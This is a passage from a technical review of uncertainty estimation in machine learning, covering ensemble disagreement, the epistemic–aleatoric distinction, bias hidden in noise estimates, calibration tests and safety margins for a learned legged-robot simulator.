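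The error that remains after combining the models, which includes everything they get wrong together, fell faster than disagreement did, by about 32% to 53% for each tenfold increase, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of the total error. Calculating the remaining error requires an estimate of how unpredictable text is even for a perfect model, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues name this as their main limitation. The trend in disagreement does not depend on that estimate.

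Ensemble members can also agree too much for reasons unrelated to size. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*) studied networks that repeatedly combine information from neighbouring points in a graph, such as junctions in a road network. Five separately trained networks made almost the same predictions. On a traffic-speed benchmark, their probability estimates were worse than a constant guess, and their uncertainty stayed low far from the measured points. Vieira and colleagues link the agreement to the smoothing effect of combining information from neighbours, and prove a bound on disagreement that depends on the shape of the graph.

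### Reusing a threshold on a larger model

Suppose an engineer tunes a digit reader on Kirsch's narrowest networks and makes it refuse any image with mutual information above 0.13, about halfway between the averages for digits (0.040) and clothing (0.228). After an upgrade to the widest networks, the average clothing image scores 0.110, and the reader accepts it. The drop in refusals would not reveal the error, because a better model would also be expected to refuse fewer images. A new threshold of 0.06, about halfway between the new averages, would make the reader refuse the average clothing image again.

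The engineer can reset the threshold using only familiar images, by choosing the value that 5% of them exceed. This keeps the rate of unnecessary refusals constant from model to model, but it does not control how many unfamiliar inputs get through. In the hole that Fellaji and Pennerath found, most would get through. The new model therefore also needs a test on inputs known to be unfamiliar.

More training data can cause the same problem even with exact Bayesian inference. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) shows that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as familiar data accumulate. The added data reduce the model's uncertainty about its parameters, but new kinds of input can still arrive.

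A margin on predicted cost requires $\beta$ times the spread to be at least as large as the actual error, which a good ranking alone does not guarantee. In the language models, error fell faster than disagreement, so an old multiplier could remain large enough on average. But that average is over ordinary text and is weak evidence about rare, high-cost cases. After changing the model, engineers have to compare the spread with measured errors again before they reuse $\beta$.

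How engineers build a larger ensemble matters as much as its size. To save computation, they may train one model partway, then branch it into copies that see the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that branching halfway through training removes about 63% of the disagreement between independently trained models. LoRA ensembles, which fine-tune small add-on weights on a shared model, reduced disagreement by a further factor of 2 to 4 compared with branching the whole model at the same point.

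Their measure behaves approximately like a variance, so a 63% loss cuts the standard deviation by about 39%. If the cost model's spread of 3.5 shrank by the same proportion, it would fall to about 2.1, and the bound would fall from 26 to 23.3. The rule would then accept a policy that it rejects when the networks are trained separately.

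## Whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be separated

People who complain that disagreement shrinks as networks grow assume that there is a definite amount of epistemic uncertainty, which a better method would measure correctly. Some researchers doubt this. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), writing about engineering models for risk and reliability in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (their word for aleatoric) if not. Two engineers with different instruments can therefore classify the same uncertainty differently and both be right.

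### The same scatter as noise and as ignorance

The vehicle in the earlier example brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a dry road and 2 on a wet one, so from 10 metres per second it stops in 10 metres or 25. If the road is wet for one stop in five, the stopping distance averages 13 metres with a standard deviation of 6. A model given only the speed estimates both figures almost exactly after 10,000 recorded stops. Further records do not reduce the 6 metres, so the scatter counts as aleatoric.

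If the engineers add a sensor for wetness, the model predicts either 10 or 25 metres and the scatter disappears. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, also treats adding measurements as a way to reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

The label can change even without a sensor. If the engineers treat the state of the road as noise, the whole variance of 36 is aleatoric under the law of total variance. If they treat it as an unknown parameter with a 20% chance of "wet", the whole variance is epistemic. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about a coin toss, which looks random until someone knows the coin's physical state. The paper concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within one model of the situation.

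The form of the model matters as well as its inputs. On a dry road, stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Suppose engineers fit a straight line to noise-free measurements of stopping distance, at speeds spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres per second. Even with unlimited data, the line has a root mean squared error of 0.75 metres, and at the top speed it predicts 8.3 metres when the vehicle needs 10.

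Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, describe two schools that classify such an error differently. The first counts any error that the best model of the chosen type still makes as aleatoric. The second counts only randomness in the outcome as aleatoric. A curve would remove this error, so the second school calls it epistemic. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can explain what a simpler one treats as irreducible noise. An engineer who follows the first school may stop looking for the missing 1.7 metres.

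Some uncertainty that isn't noise still can't be reduced by collecting more of the same data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the outcome depends on a hidden yes-or-no fact that the training data contain no information about. One bit of uncertainty remains after any amount of such data, but a single observation of a different kind removes it. A robot whose data all came from a flat floor is in a similar position. A plan to reduce uncertainty by collecting more data therefore has to specify what kind of data to collect.

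### Two beliefs about a coin

Even when everyone agrees on the model, they may disagree about how to measure the epistemic part. The entropy formula uses mutual information. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, test it on two beliefs about a coin:

| Belief about the chance of heads | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
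|---|---|---|---|
| Any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 1 bit | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |

In both cases the average chance of heads is 50%, so the total is 1 bit. Under the first belief, the aleatoric part is the average entropy over all possible coins,

$$\int_0^1 \big[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big]\,dp = \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.72,$$

which leaves 0.28 bits for the epistemic part. Under the second belief, each possible coin is perfectly predictable, so the whole bit is epistemic.

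Mutual information assigns less epistemic uncertainty to a uniform belief about a coin's bias than to a belief split evenly between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Wimmer and colleagues find this backwards, because people commonly use the uniform belief to represent complete ignorance, while someone with the second belief has ruled out every coin except two. They propose that epistemic uncertainty should be highest under the uniform belief, and conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

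Kirchhof and colleagues report that other researchers, who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement, see no error. They consider the second belief the most uncertain one possible because its two hypotheses disagree as much as possible. A third group defines epistemic uncertainty by distance from the training data and could not rank the two beliefs without knowing how much data each was based on.

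Mutual information correctly measures how much one toss would reveal about the coin. Under the second belief, one toss would remove all uncertainty. Under the first, a toss that lands heads raises the chance of heads on the next toss to two thirds, which lowers the total uncertainty only from 1 bit to 0.92. If heads means a collision, the predicted risk is 50% under both beliefs, and a cautious system should refuse to act. The difference between the beliefs matters only for deciding what to do next. The first case might need dozens of trials to resolve, while the second would need only one, although that trial could itself be a collision.

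Wimmer and colleagues also object that mutual information changes when a belief distribution shifts without changing shape. For example, two models that put the risk of harm at 1% and 11% have a mutual information of 0.037 bits, while two that put it at 45% and 55% have only 0.007 bits. The variance is 0.0025 in both cases.

In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) reply that each measure follows from a choice of loss function, which sets how heavily each prediction error is penalized. Logarithmic loss leads to mutual information and gives a gap of a given size more weight near 0% or 100%, while squared loss leads to variance. If the aim is to limit the number of harmful events, a gap of 10 percentage points changes the expected number by the same amount anywhere on the scale, so variance suits the decision rule better. But variance is still open to the first objection,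 because it is lower for the uniform belief about the coin (0.083) than for the split one (0.25).

The aleatoric part depends on belief just as much. It was 0.72 bits for the unknown coin, but the real coin could have an entropy of 0 or 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues tested this on images by increasing the training set from 1% to 100% of the available data. The true noise did not change, yet the aleatoric estimates started high and fell in three of four cases. When they shrank the images to 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed, but the epistemic estimates mostly stayed very low.

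In another test, they trained classifiers on rectangles and then showed them irregular polygons. A deep ensemble raised its estimates of both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A Laplace approximation, which places a normal distribution around the weights of one trained network, raised almost only the epistemic estimate and gave about five times as much total uncertainty. The two methods would have given an engineer different explanations for the system's uncertainty.

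### Bias that ends up in the noise estimate

Biased predictions cause a more serious problem for safety margins. Jiménez and colleagues start from the standard division of expected squared error. Let $f(x)$ be the true average outcome, $\hat f(x)$ the prediction of one trained network, and $\bar f(x)$ the average prediction over many possible data sets and training runs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(f(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat f(x)\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

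The noise is aleatoric, and Jiménez and colleagues count the other two terms, bias and variance, as epistemic. The variance arises because a different data set, or different random choices in training such as the starting weights, would have produced a different network. A deep ensemble varies only the random choices, so the disagreement among its members doesn't capture the bias or the variation between data sets.

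Jiménez and colleagues generated data from a known function of one variable. The function oscillates quickly with almost no noise at low inputs, and is simple but noisy at high inputs. They trained an ensemble of ten networks on one data set. For comparison, they drew 20 data sets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. These 200 networks gave a direct estimate of the variance due to the choice of data set and the variance due to random choices in training. The ensemble's disagreement covered only the variance due to random choices in training. Every other method they tried also gave epistemic estimates below the reference, including bagging, which is meant to imitate new data sets.

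The ensemble also failed on the left side, where its predictions missed the true function. The networks disagreed little there, yet they estimated far too much noise. Each network learns its noise level from its own errors, so wherever its average prediction is wrong, the estimate approaches

$$\hat\sigma^2(x) \approx \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2.$$

The paper writes $y$ in place of $f(x)$ here, which would count the noise twice if $y$ is a noisy measurement.

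This is dangerous because the decision rule ignores whatever the model attributes to noise. Suppose the true expected cost of a policy is 26, above the limit of 25, and single episodes vary around it with a standard deviation of 4. All the networks predict about 19, with a spread of 2.5, so the bound is 24, as in the running example, and the rule accepts the policy. If the training data included similar episodes, the networks' noise estimate would be about 8.1, the square root of 4² + 7², because it would combine the real noise with the prediction error of 7.

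Jiménez and colleagues recommend that users check for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and use several methods that capture different parts of the uncertainty. In the example, comparing predicted and recorded average costs would reveal the gap. They also advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. A lower bound can justify rejecting a policy, because the correct margin would be at least as large, but not accepting one.

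This advice is a sensible precaution, but it is not guaranteed to hold. On the shifted California housing data, the deep ensemble's members disagreed by far more than the ensemble's error, even though disagreement leaves out two sources of error.

Alamri and colleagues dispute that the omission is a defect. They argue that bias is the gap between a model and reality, which no model can calculate from its own beliefs, so a measure of the model's uncertainty should not be expected to include it. They describe a benchmark by Wizgall and others (2026) that keeps real input data but generates the outcomes from a Gaussian process, so that the correct uncertainties are known. The methods' estimates again followed the variance and responded only weakly to bias. The two sides agree on these facts and disagree only about whether "uncertainty" should include bias. A safety margin has to cover the actual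 error, so users need to allow for bias under either definition.

### Benchmarks of the two estimates

Distinguishing epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is useful in practice only if the two estimates behave differently. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reimplemented a wide range of methods, tested them on ImageNet photographs, and found none that produced two separate estimates, each tailored to one kind of uncertainty.

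Kirchhof and colleagues report rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, across methods that included deep ensembles and Gaussian processes. At 0.999, the two estimates put images in almost the same order, so a system that refuses the 5% of images with the highest epistemic estimates would refuse nearly the same ones using the aleatoric estimates.

In tasks designed to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar images about as well as epistemic ones, and epistemic estimates predicted disagreement between human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones. This is stronger evidence that the methods fail to separate them than a high correlation between the estimates, which could also arise if unusual photographs tend to be ambiguous.

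Epistemic uncertainty estimates may be least reliable when the data are ambiguous. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) cites work by Tomov and others (2025) in which existing estimators became almost random when aleatoric uncertainty was substantial. Grünefeld and colleagues propose a method that needs no ensemble and estimates epistemic uncertainty from how strongly a model's answer would change if its weights changed slightly. They used it to predict which answers from language models were correct. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with several plausible answers, combining both kinds of uncertainty gave an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. On factual questions from TriviaQA, the result was close to chance.

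Separation works better when each estimate has its own source of information. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents CREDENCE, a text classifier that first predicts simple attributes, such as whether a review praises the service. Five small add-on networks predict each attribute, and their disagreement is the epistemic estimate. A separate output learns to predict how much human annotators disagree, which gives the aleatoric estimate. The table shows rank correlations for CREDENCE, using its smallest language model, and for an ordinary deep ensemble.

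| Data set | Epistemic estimate and model errors: ensemble | CREDENCE | Aleatoric estimate and human disagreement: ensemble | CREDENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Emotions | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Hate speech | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

The aleatoric estimate improved much more than the epistemic one, as expected, because only the aleatoric one received new labels. CREDENCE was slightly less accurate than the ensemble on all three data sets. Mukherjee and colleagues claim that the two estimates cannot merge because they come from different parameters, but both depend on the same language model, so they could still be correlated.

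For a cost model, repeated episodes can serve the same purpose as the human annotators. If a system runs the same policy many times from the same starting conditions, the spread of the costs measures the noise directly, regardless of what the networks predict.

### Uncertainty defined by a decision

Critics of the measures may still want to keep the distinction. *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (Sale and others, 2026) defends it and, according to Alamri and colleagues, attributes the problems to the limits of current mathematical frameworks. Sale and Hüllermeier, two of the paper's four authors, also worked on the coin paper. The two positions are compatible, because the distinction can be sound even if the formulas for measuring it are poor.

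Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers have asked two words to cover too many different quantities. They start instead from a decision and a loss $\ell(a,z)$ for taking action $a$ when the truth is $z$. Uncertainty is then the smallest loss that the decision maker can expect, given current beliefs $p_n$:

$$h[p_n] = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{p_n(z)}\big[\ell(a,z)\big].$$

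With squared error as the loss, $h$ is the variance, and with logarithmic loss it is the entropy. The reducible part is the expected fall in $h$ after new data, so one has to specify which data and how the model will learn from them.

Suppose the vehicle must stop for an obstacle 20 metres ahead. At 10 metres per second it hits the obstacle if the road is wet, but at 8 it stops in time on any road. A collision has a loss of 100 and driving slowly has a loss of 5. With a 20% chance of a wet road, the faster speed has an expected loss of 20, so driving slowly is best and $h$ is 5. With a wetness sensor, the vehicle would slow down only on wet roads, and its expected loss would be 1. The sensor would therefore reduce the uncertainty by 4, but more records of speed and stopping distance would not reduce it. If the obstacle were 30 metres away, the vehicle could stop from either speed and $h$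 would be 0, although the variance of the stopping distance at 10 metres per second would still be 36.

Under this definition, Bickford Smith and colleagues describe mutual information as an estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty that can be very inaccurate. For the coin of unknown bias, the estimate is that unlimited tosses will remove 0.28 bits of uncertainty about the next toss. If the coin is actually fair, the tosses will remove none, and if it always lands heads, they will remove the full bit. Bickford Smith and colleagues consider mutual information more useful as a rough guide to how much the next observation will reduce a model's uncertainty about its parameters.

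The approach does not correct wrong beliefs. The expected loss of 5 is accurate only because driving slowly is safe in any weather. If the engineers had wrongly put the chance of a wet road at 2%, the faster speed would have had an expected loss of 2 and they would have chosen it. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that the best action under a set of beliefs can be bad in reality, and that evaluation needs evidence from outside the model.

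### Testing the spread against observed frequencies

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes such a check for yes-or-no outcomes, which he calls epistemic calibration. Suppose a model has two members, and consider all the inputs for which they put the chance of a collision at exactly 10% and 90%. The model passes if collisions occur in 50% of these cases, the average of the two forecasts, and if the observed frequency also matches the average forecast for every other combination of forecasts. Hoarau proves that this is equivalent to requiring that, in each group, the variance of the members' forecasts equal their average squared distance from the observed frequency.

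The variance of the two forecasts, 10% and 90%, is 0.16. If collisions occur in half the cases, both forecasts are off by 0.4, so the average squared distance is also 0.16 and the model passes. If collisions occur in 80% of cases, the squared distances are 0.49 and 0.01, which average 0.25. The extra 0.09 is the squared bias of the mean forecast, which is 50% and therefore 0.3 too low.

An ordinary calibration check can miss this. Suppose there is a second group of the same size in which both members predict 50%, and collisions occur in 20% of cases. Across the two groups, the average forecast of 50% matches the collision rate, so the model looks calibrated even though it is wrong in each group.

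Hoarau also proves that in a model that passes the test, the spread contains no information about the outcome beyond the mean forecast. He presents this as compatible with Jiménez and colleagues' argument, because it means that a calibrated spread cannot encode bias. In his experiments, methods with similar predictive performance differed substantially on the test.

The test can miss errors that matter for safety. Suppose both members forecast 50% for every input in a group and the observed frequency is 50%, so a spread of zero passes the test. Half of those inputs could always lead to a collision and the other half never, and every forecast would then be wrong by 50 percentage points. Hoarau acknowledges that he measures bias against the group average, not against the truth at each input, so his test has the same limit as marginal coverage. It also needs enough recorded outcomes in each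 group, which engineers will rarely have for policies they have so far considered too risky to run.

### Collecting data or changing the action

An older line of work examines whether classifying an uncertainty as epistemic or aleatoric changes the decision. A nuclear-safety report by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) set out to test how far a study's insights depend on how analysts classify each uncertainty. The same check works for a cost limit. Engineers can calculate the decision twice, treating the disputed uncertainty as aleatoric in one calculation and epistemic in the other. They need to settle its classification only if the two results differ.

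Whether they differ depends on what the limit applies to. Suppose it applies to single episodes, and at most 5% of them may cost more than 25. Two policies both have a predicted cost of 19:

| Policy | Noise (standard deviation) | Spread | Total | Predicted share of episodes above 25 | Share if the prediction of 19 proves exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4.12 | 7.3% | almost 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4.12 | 7.3% | 6.7% |

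The shares assume normal distributions. Total uncertainty is enough to reject both policies for now. The split matters for the next step, because more data might make policy A acceptable, while policy B would probably still fail. For B, the engineers need a different action or a new measurement that explains some of the noise. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly recommend that users of their text classifier collect data when epistemic uncertainty is high, send the case to a person when aleatoric uncertainty is high, and abstain when both are. A wrong split would waste effort here, but it would not let an unsafe policy through.

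Mistaking bias for noise matters more when the limit is on expected cost. Noise averages out over many episodes, so the rule leaves it out of the margin, along with any bias that the model has recorded as noise. This is how the policy with a true cost of 26 passed. Using total uncertainty would have given that policy a bound of about 36 and led to its rejection, but it would also rule out many safe policies whose costs vary between episodes. Where repeated runs of comparable policies exist, engineers can measure the noise from the scatter between runs and subtract only that amount from the total variance. The rest, including bias that the model mistook for noise, stays in the margin.

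## A robot's learned simulator: measuring whether error bars match errors

Engineers can test a learned simulator against recordings of the real robot. They start the model from a recorded state, feed it the recorded actions, and compare its predictions with the states that followed. They can then compare the error in each prediction with the model's error bar. The error bars may not be wider where the errors are larger, or they may be too wide or too narrow for the errors.

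### Measuring order and size

Coverage at one standard deviation is the share of errors no larger than the spread, and coverage at two standard deviations is the share no larger than twice the spread. If the predictions are calibrated and the errors are normally distributed, these shares are 68% and 95%. The error-to-spread ratio is the average absolute error divided by the average spread. It should be about 0.80, because values from a normal distribution lie on average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ standard deviations from the mean. A ratio of 8 therefore means the spread is about ten times too small.

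Spearman's rank correlation ranks the predictions by spread and by error, then compares the two rankings. The result is +1 if a larger spread always comes with a larger error, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. Multiplying every spread by 10 does not change the result, because only the order matters.

In this made-up example, two methods give spreads for the same four predictions, whose errors are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

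| Method | Spreads | Rank correlation | Coverage at one standard deviation | Error-to-spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | +1 | 0% | 10 |
| B | 3.1 for all four | none | 75% | 0.81 |

Method A is the better choice for deciding which prediction to check first, but it is useless for setting a safety margin. Method B's margin is about right on average, although it is too wide for the first prediction and too narrow for the last.

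Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, check all probability levels at once with a reliability curve. For each level $p_j$, such as 10% or 90%, they compute the share $\hat p_j$ of outcomes that fall below the model's predicted quantile at that level. If the model is calibrated, $\hat p_j = p_j$ at every level and the curve is a straight line. They summarise the departures from this line as a calibration error, $\sum_j (p_j - \hat p_j)^2$.

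A model that ignores the robot's state and always predicts the overall distribution of outcomes is perfectly calibrated but not useful. Useful predictions are both calibrated and sharp, meaning narrow. Proper scoring rules reward both qualities, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. One such rule, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), extends the absolute error to a whole predicted distribution, and lower scores are better. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that two models with the same score can differ in calibration. They argue that for planning it is much better to be calibrated than sharp.

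All these statistics compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which may contain noise. Disagreement between ensemble members does not include that noise, so it can look too small even when it measures epistemic uncertainty correctly. The comparison is fair for total uncertainty, which includes the noise, or when the noise is small.

### A test of RWM-U on recorded walking

RWM-U is a learned simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Li, Krause and Hutter built it to train walking policies without a physics simulator. Five output networks each predict the robot's next state. The spread is the standard deviation of their mean predictions, and training subtracts it from the reward at each step.

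Li and colleagues write that this disagreement "closely follows the trend of the prediction error". They do not claim that it gives a calibrated interval, but if the spread is too small by a constant factor, the penalty weight can compensate.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured both the order and the size of the spread, using the released model and several rebuilt ones. The data were ten 20-second episodes recorded at 50 steps a second. Singh cut them into 20 non-overlapping stretches of 400 steps and had the model predict up to 368 steps ahead in each. RWM-U's own rollouts last 100 steps, or two seconds.

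For the released model, the spread was too small at every length of prediction. Each row pools all the steps up to that length.

| Steps predicted | Coverage at one standard deviation | Coverage at two standard deviations | Error-to-spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2% | 30.1% | 8.3 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 19.8% | 15.1 |
| 32 | 7.0% | 13.7% | 22.6 |
| 100 | 4.6% | 9.3% | 33.4 |
| 368 | 3.6% | 7.2% | 34.4 |
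| *Calibrated* | *68%* | *95%* | *0.80* |

The spread was much better at ranking errors, with a rank correlation of +0.90 over 100 steps. Some of that correlation arises because later predictions are worse, so a simple step counter would also rank them. But the spread ranked errors better than the step counter for every length from 8 steps on, and a correlation of +0.42 remained after Singh removed the effects of time and of differences between rollouts.

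Singh also compared disagreement with the size of the model's predicted change for the next step, a signal that needs no ensemble. Disagreement ranked errors better on 70 shorter stretches, but the planned test on whole stretches was inconclusive.

The state has 45 components, so a 100-step test on 20 stretches produces 90,000 predicted values. But the joints move together and neighbouring steps are alike, so Singh treats each stretch as a single independent case. Four stretches were too few in an early analysis, where disagreement at one step was positively related to error in only 23 of the 45 components, no better than chance. With 20 stretches, the relation was positive in 44.

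Mistakes in the evaluation code can also increase the measured error. The released code paired each state with the action from the wrong step, which alone raised the one-step error by 55%. Singh corrected this before computing the results above.

The evidence comes from an unreviewed preprint and covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. The released dataset contains 0.13% as much data as Li and colleagues used for training. It is unknown which recordings the released model was trained on, so it may perform worse on new data. Singh trained no policy, so the study does not show whether the undersized spread makes RWM-U's policies worse.

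### Why the spread was too small

The released model's spread is already too small at one step, before errors can accumulate. It would have to be 6.6 times larger to reach 68% coverage. For ensembles that Singh trained with the same design and tested on episodes not used in training, the factor was 2.6.

The five output networks all take as input the same summary of the robot's past, produced by one recurrent network, the shared trunk. The trunk and the output networks together are called an ensemble, but its members have 89% of their parameters in common. If the trunk loses information about the state, all five members share the resulting error.

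To measure the effect of sharing, Singh trained five complete networks separately. At 100 steps, the error-to-spread ratio was 5.2, compared with 10.5 for the shared design, and coverage rose from 8% to 15%, still far below 68%. About 70% of the improvement in the ratio came from a larger spread and the rest from smaller errors. The separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so some of the gain may come from size.

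The spread falls further behind the error along a rollout because the released evaluation code averages the five predictions after each step and gives every member that average as its next input. Suppose a robot moves 0.9 units per step, and two members predict steps of 0.9 and 1.1. After one step, the average prediction is 1.0, so the error and the spread are both 0.1. After 100 steps, the robot is at 90. If both members continue from the average position at each step, they start the last step from 99 and predict 99.9 and 100.1, so the error has grown to 10 but the spread is still 0.1. If each member continues from its own predictions, they end at 90 and 110, and the spread is 10.

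When Singh ran each member of the released model on its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. The separately trained networks reached 60% on four held-out stretches, but ensembles of three such networks reached only 48% on a larger test of 20 stretches. Separate rollouts cannot correct the shortfall already present at one step.

The penalty is meant to cover the model's error on the next step from each state that a policy visits, so it does not have to grow along the rollout. The factor of 6.6 at one step is therefore more important for judging the penalty than these long-range figures. RWM-U's policy training also feeds predictions back differently from the evaluation code, following one ensemble member at a time, and Singh did not test that version. The long-range figures are evidence against the claim, in later versions of the RWM-U paper, that uncertainty is "effectively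 propagated over long horizons", at least as the evaluation code computes it.

Each member also predicts its own noise level, but adding this would not help, because at one step it was about 1,800 times smaller than the error. Li and colleagues interpret the low value as a sign that the robot's environment has little randomness. Singh traces it to the training loss, which draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and squares its distance from the true value $y$. With predicted mean $\mu$ and noise $\sigma$, the expected loss is

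$$(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

which is smallest when $\sigma = 0$, however noisy the data are. The likelihood loss that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use does not have this problem. On artificial data with known noise, the released loss gave noise estimates about 22 times too small, while the likelihood loss gave nearly the right average level. An engineer can find this kind of fault by reading the code, before any data are available.

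### Uncertainty penalties on other simulated robots

The rank correlation of +0.90 comes from recorded walking, not from states that a policy reached by exploiting the model's errors. Lu, Ball and colleagues tested uncertainty penalties on such states in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained ensembles on recordings of two simulated robots, HalfCheetah, which runs, and Hopper, which hops on one leg. Then they trained policies in the learned models without any penalty and selected the five whose predicted rewards most exceeded their real ones. They replayed the states and actions from these policies' rollouts in the physics simulator and compared its next states with the ones the models had predicted.

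The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared error. "Other recordings" are data from different policies on the same robot, and "exploiting policies" are the five selected ones.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the combined prediction | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
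| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise level predicted by a member | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

On HalfCheetah, every penalty ranked errors less well after a policy had exploited the model, and Lu and colleagues conclude that researchers need better penalties for this case. RWM-U's ranking might weaken in the same way, but no one has tested it. The third row is the penalty that Ma and colleagues use for ordinary state inputs. It ranked errors almost as well as the others, so the collapse of the noise estimate in RWM-U does not occur in all such ensembles.

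Lu and colleagues also used the penalties to detect the largest errors. For the worst 1% of steps, the standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.93 but an average precision of only 0.25, so roughly three quarters of the steps it flagged were not among the worst. The penalties detected model errors better than they detected distance from the training data. They sometimes gave low uncertainty far from the data, which is not always a mistake because a model can still be accurate there.

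The size of a penalty also means little by itself. When Lu and colleagues tuned the penalty weight separately for 12 tasks, the best values ranged from 0.21 to 39, although the tasks also used different types of penalty. Adding members to the ensemble changed the scale of penalties based on a maximum. The tuned method scored 65 on average, compared with 34 for an existing method, but the tuning appears to have relied on running policies in the true environment, so it cannot supply a safety margin for a first trial.

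### Correcting the size with recorded errors

Kuleshov and colleagues recalibrate a model in two steps:

1. For each recorded outcome, find the probability that the model gave to a value at or below it. Count how often the outcomes fall below each such level.
2. Fit a rising curve that converts the model's probabilities into the observed frequencies, and apply the curve to all new predictions.

If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the model's 95th percentile, the curve changes that 95% to 80%. The model stays the same, so the method works with any network that outputs a distribution.

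Recalibration reduced the calibration error of a neural network with dropout on all eight small data sets tested, for example from 0.205 to 0.017 on car data. It improved a Bayesian linear model on six and made it slightly worse on two. On daily grocery sales, most outcomes fell outside the network's original 90% intervals, and about 90% fell inside the recalibrated ones. Kuleshov and colleagues fitted the recalibration curve on the training data and saw no serious overfitting. Singh found that using training episodes instead of new ones made little difference at one step, but at 100 steps it made the spread look better, lowering the error-to-spread ratio by about a third. Separate data for recalibration are therefore safer for long rollouts.

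With enough data, the recalibrated intervals contain the stated share of outcomes on average, for cases like those used to fit the curve. But the method breaks down when the original spread is extremely small compared with the errors. Covering 68% of RWM-U's errors at 100 steps takes about 31 spreads, and at ordinary precision a computer rounds the predicted probability of falling below such a value to exactly 1. The curve cannot distinguish between cases that all have probability 1, so engineers have to scale up the spread itself.

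Malik and colleagues added recalibration to the training loop of a planning system. After every trial, they split the recorded steps in two, trained the dynamics model on one part, fitted the recalibration curve on the other, and planned the next trial with the corrected model. On the HalfCheetah robot, the system reached near-optimal performance after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the leading method needed. On two other control tasks, it did at least as well as the uncalibrated version.

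They also tested an inventory problem in which a shop loses goods if it orders too much and loses sales if it orders too little. Recalibration cut the total loss from 20,506 units to 16,793, or 18%, although the paper's text gives the improvement as 14%. It increased waste but reduced lost sales by more.

None of these experiments had a safety limit. Malik and colleagues note that an uncalibrated model can still plan well if it ranks actions correctly, so better rewards are only indirect evidence of better calibration. They also warn that recalibration can produce intervals that are correct on average but very wide if the original forecasts are of different types.

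Later research has looked at whether recalibration reduces accuracy. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) compares its method with that of Kuleshov and colleagues on linear models, Bayesian networks and deep ensembles. The score it uses penalises intervals that are too wide as well as those that miss the outcome.

For RWM-U, Singh multiplied the spread by a factor fitted separately for each prediction length, because the factor needed for 68% coverage rises from 6.6 at one step to 42 over 368 steps. Singh fitted the factors on nine episodes and tested them on the tenth, holding out each episode in turn. The procedure resembles conformal prediction, which sizes intervals from past errors, but Singh does not claim the coverage guarantee that conformal prediction offers.

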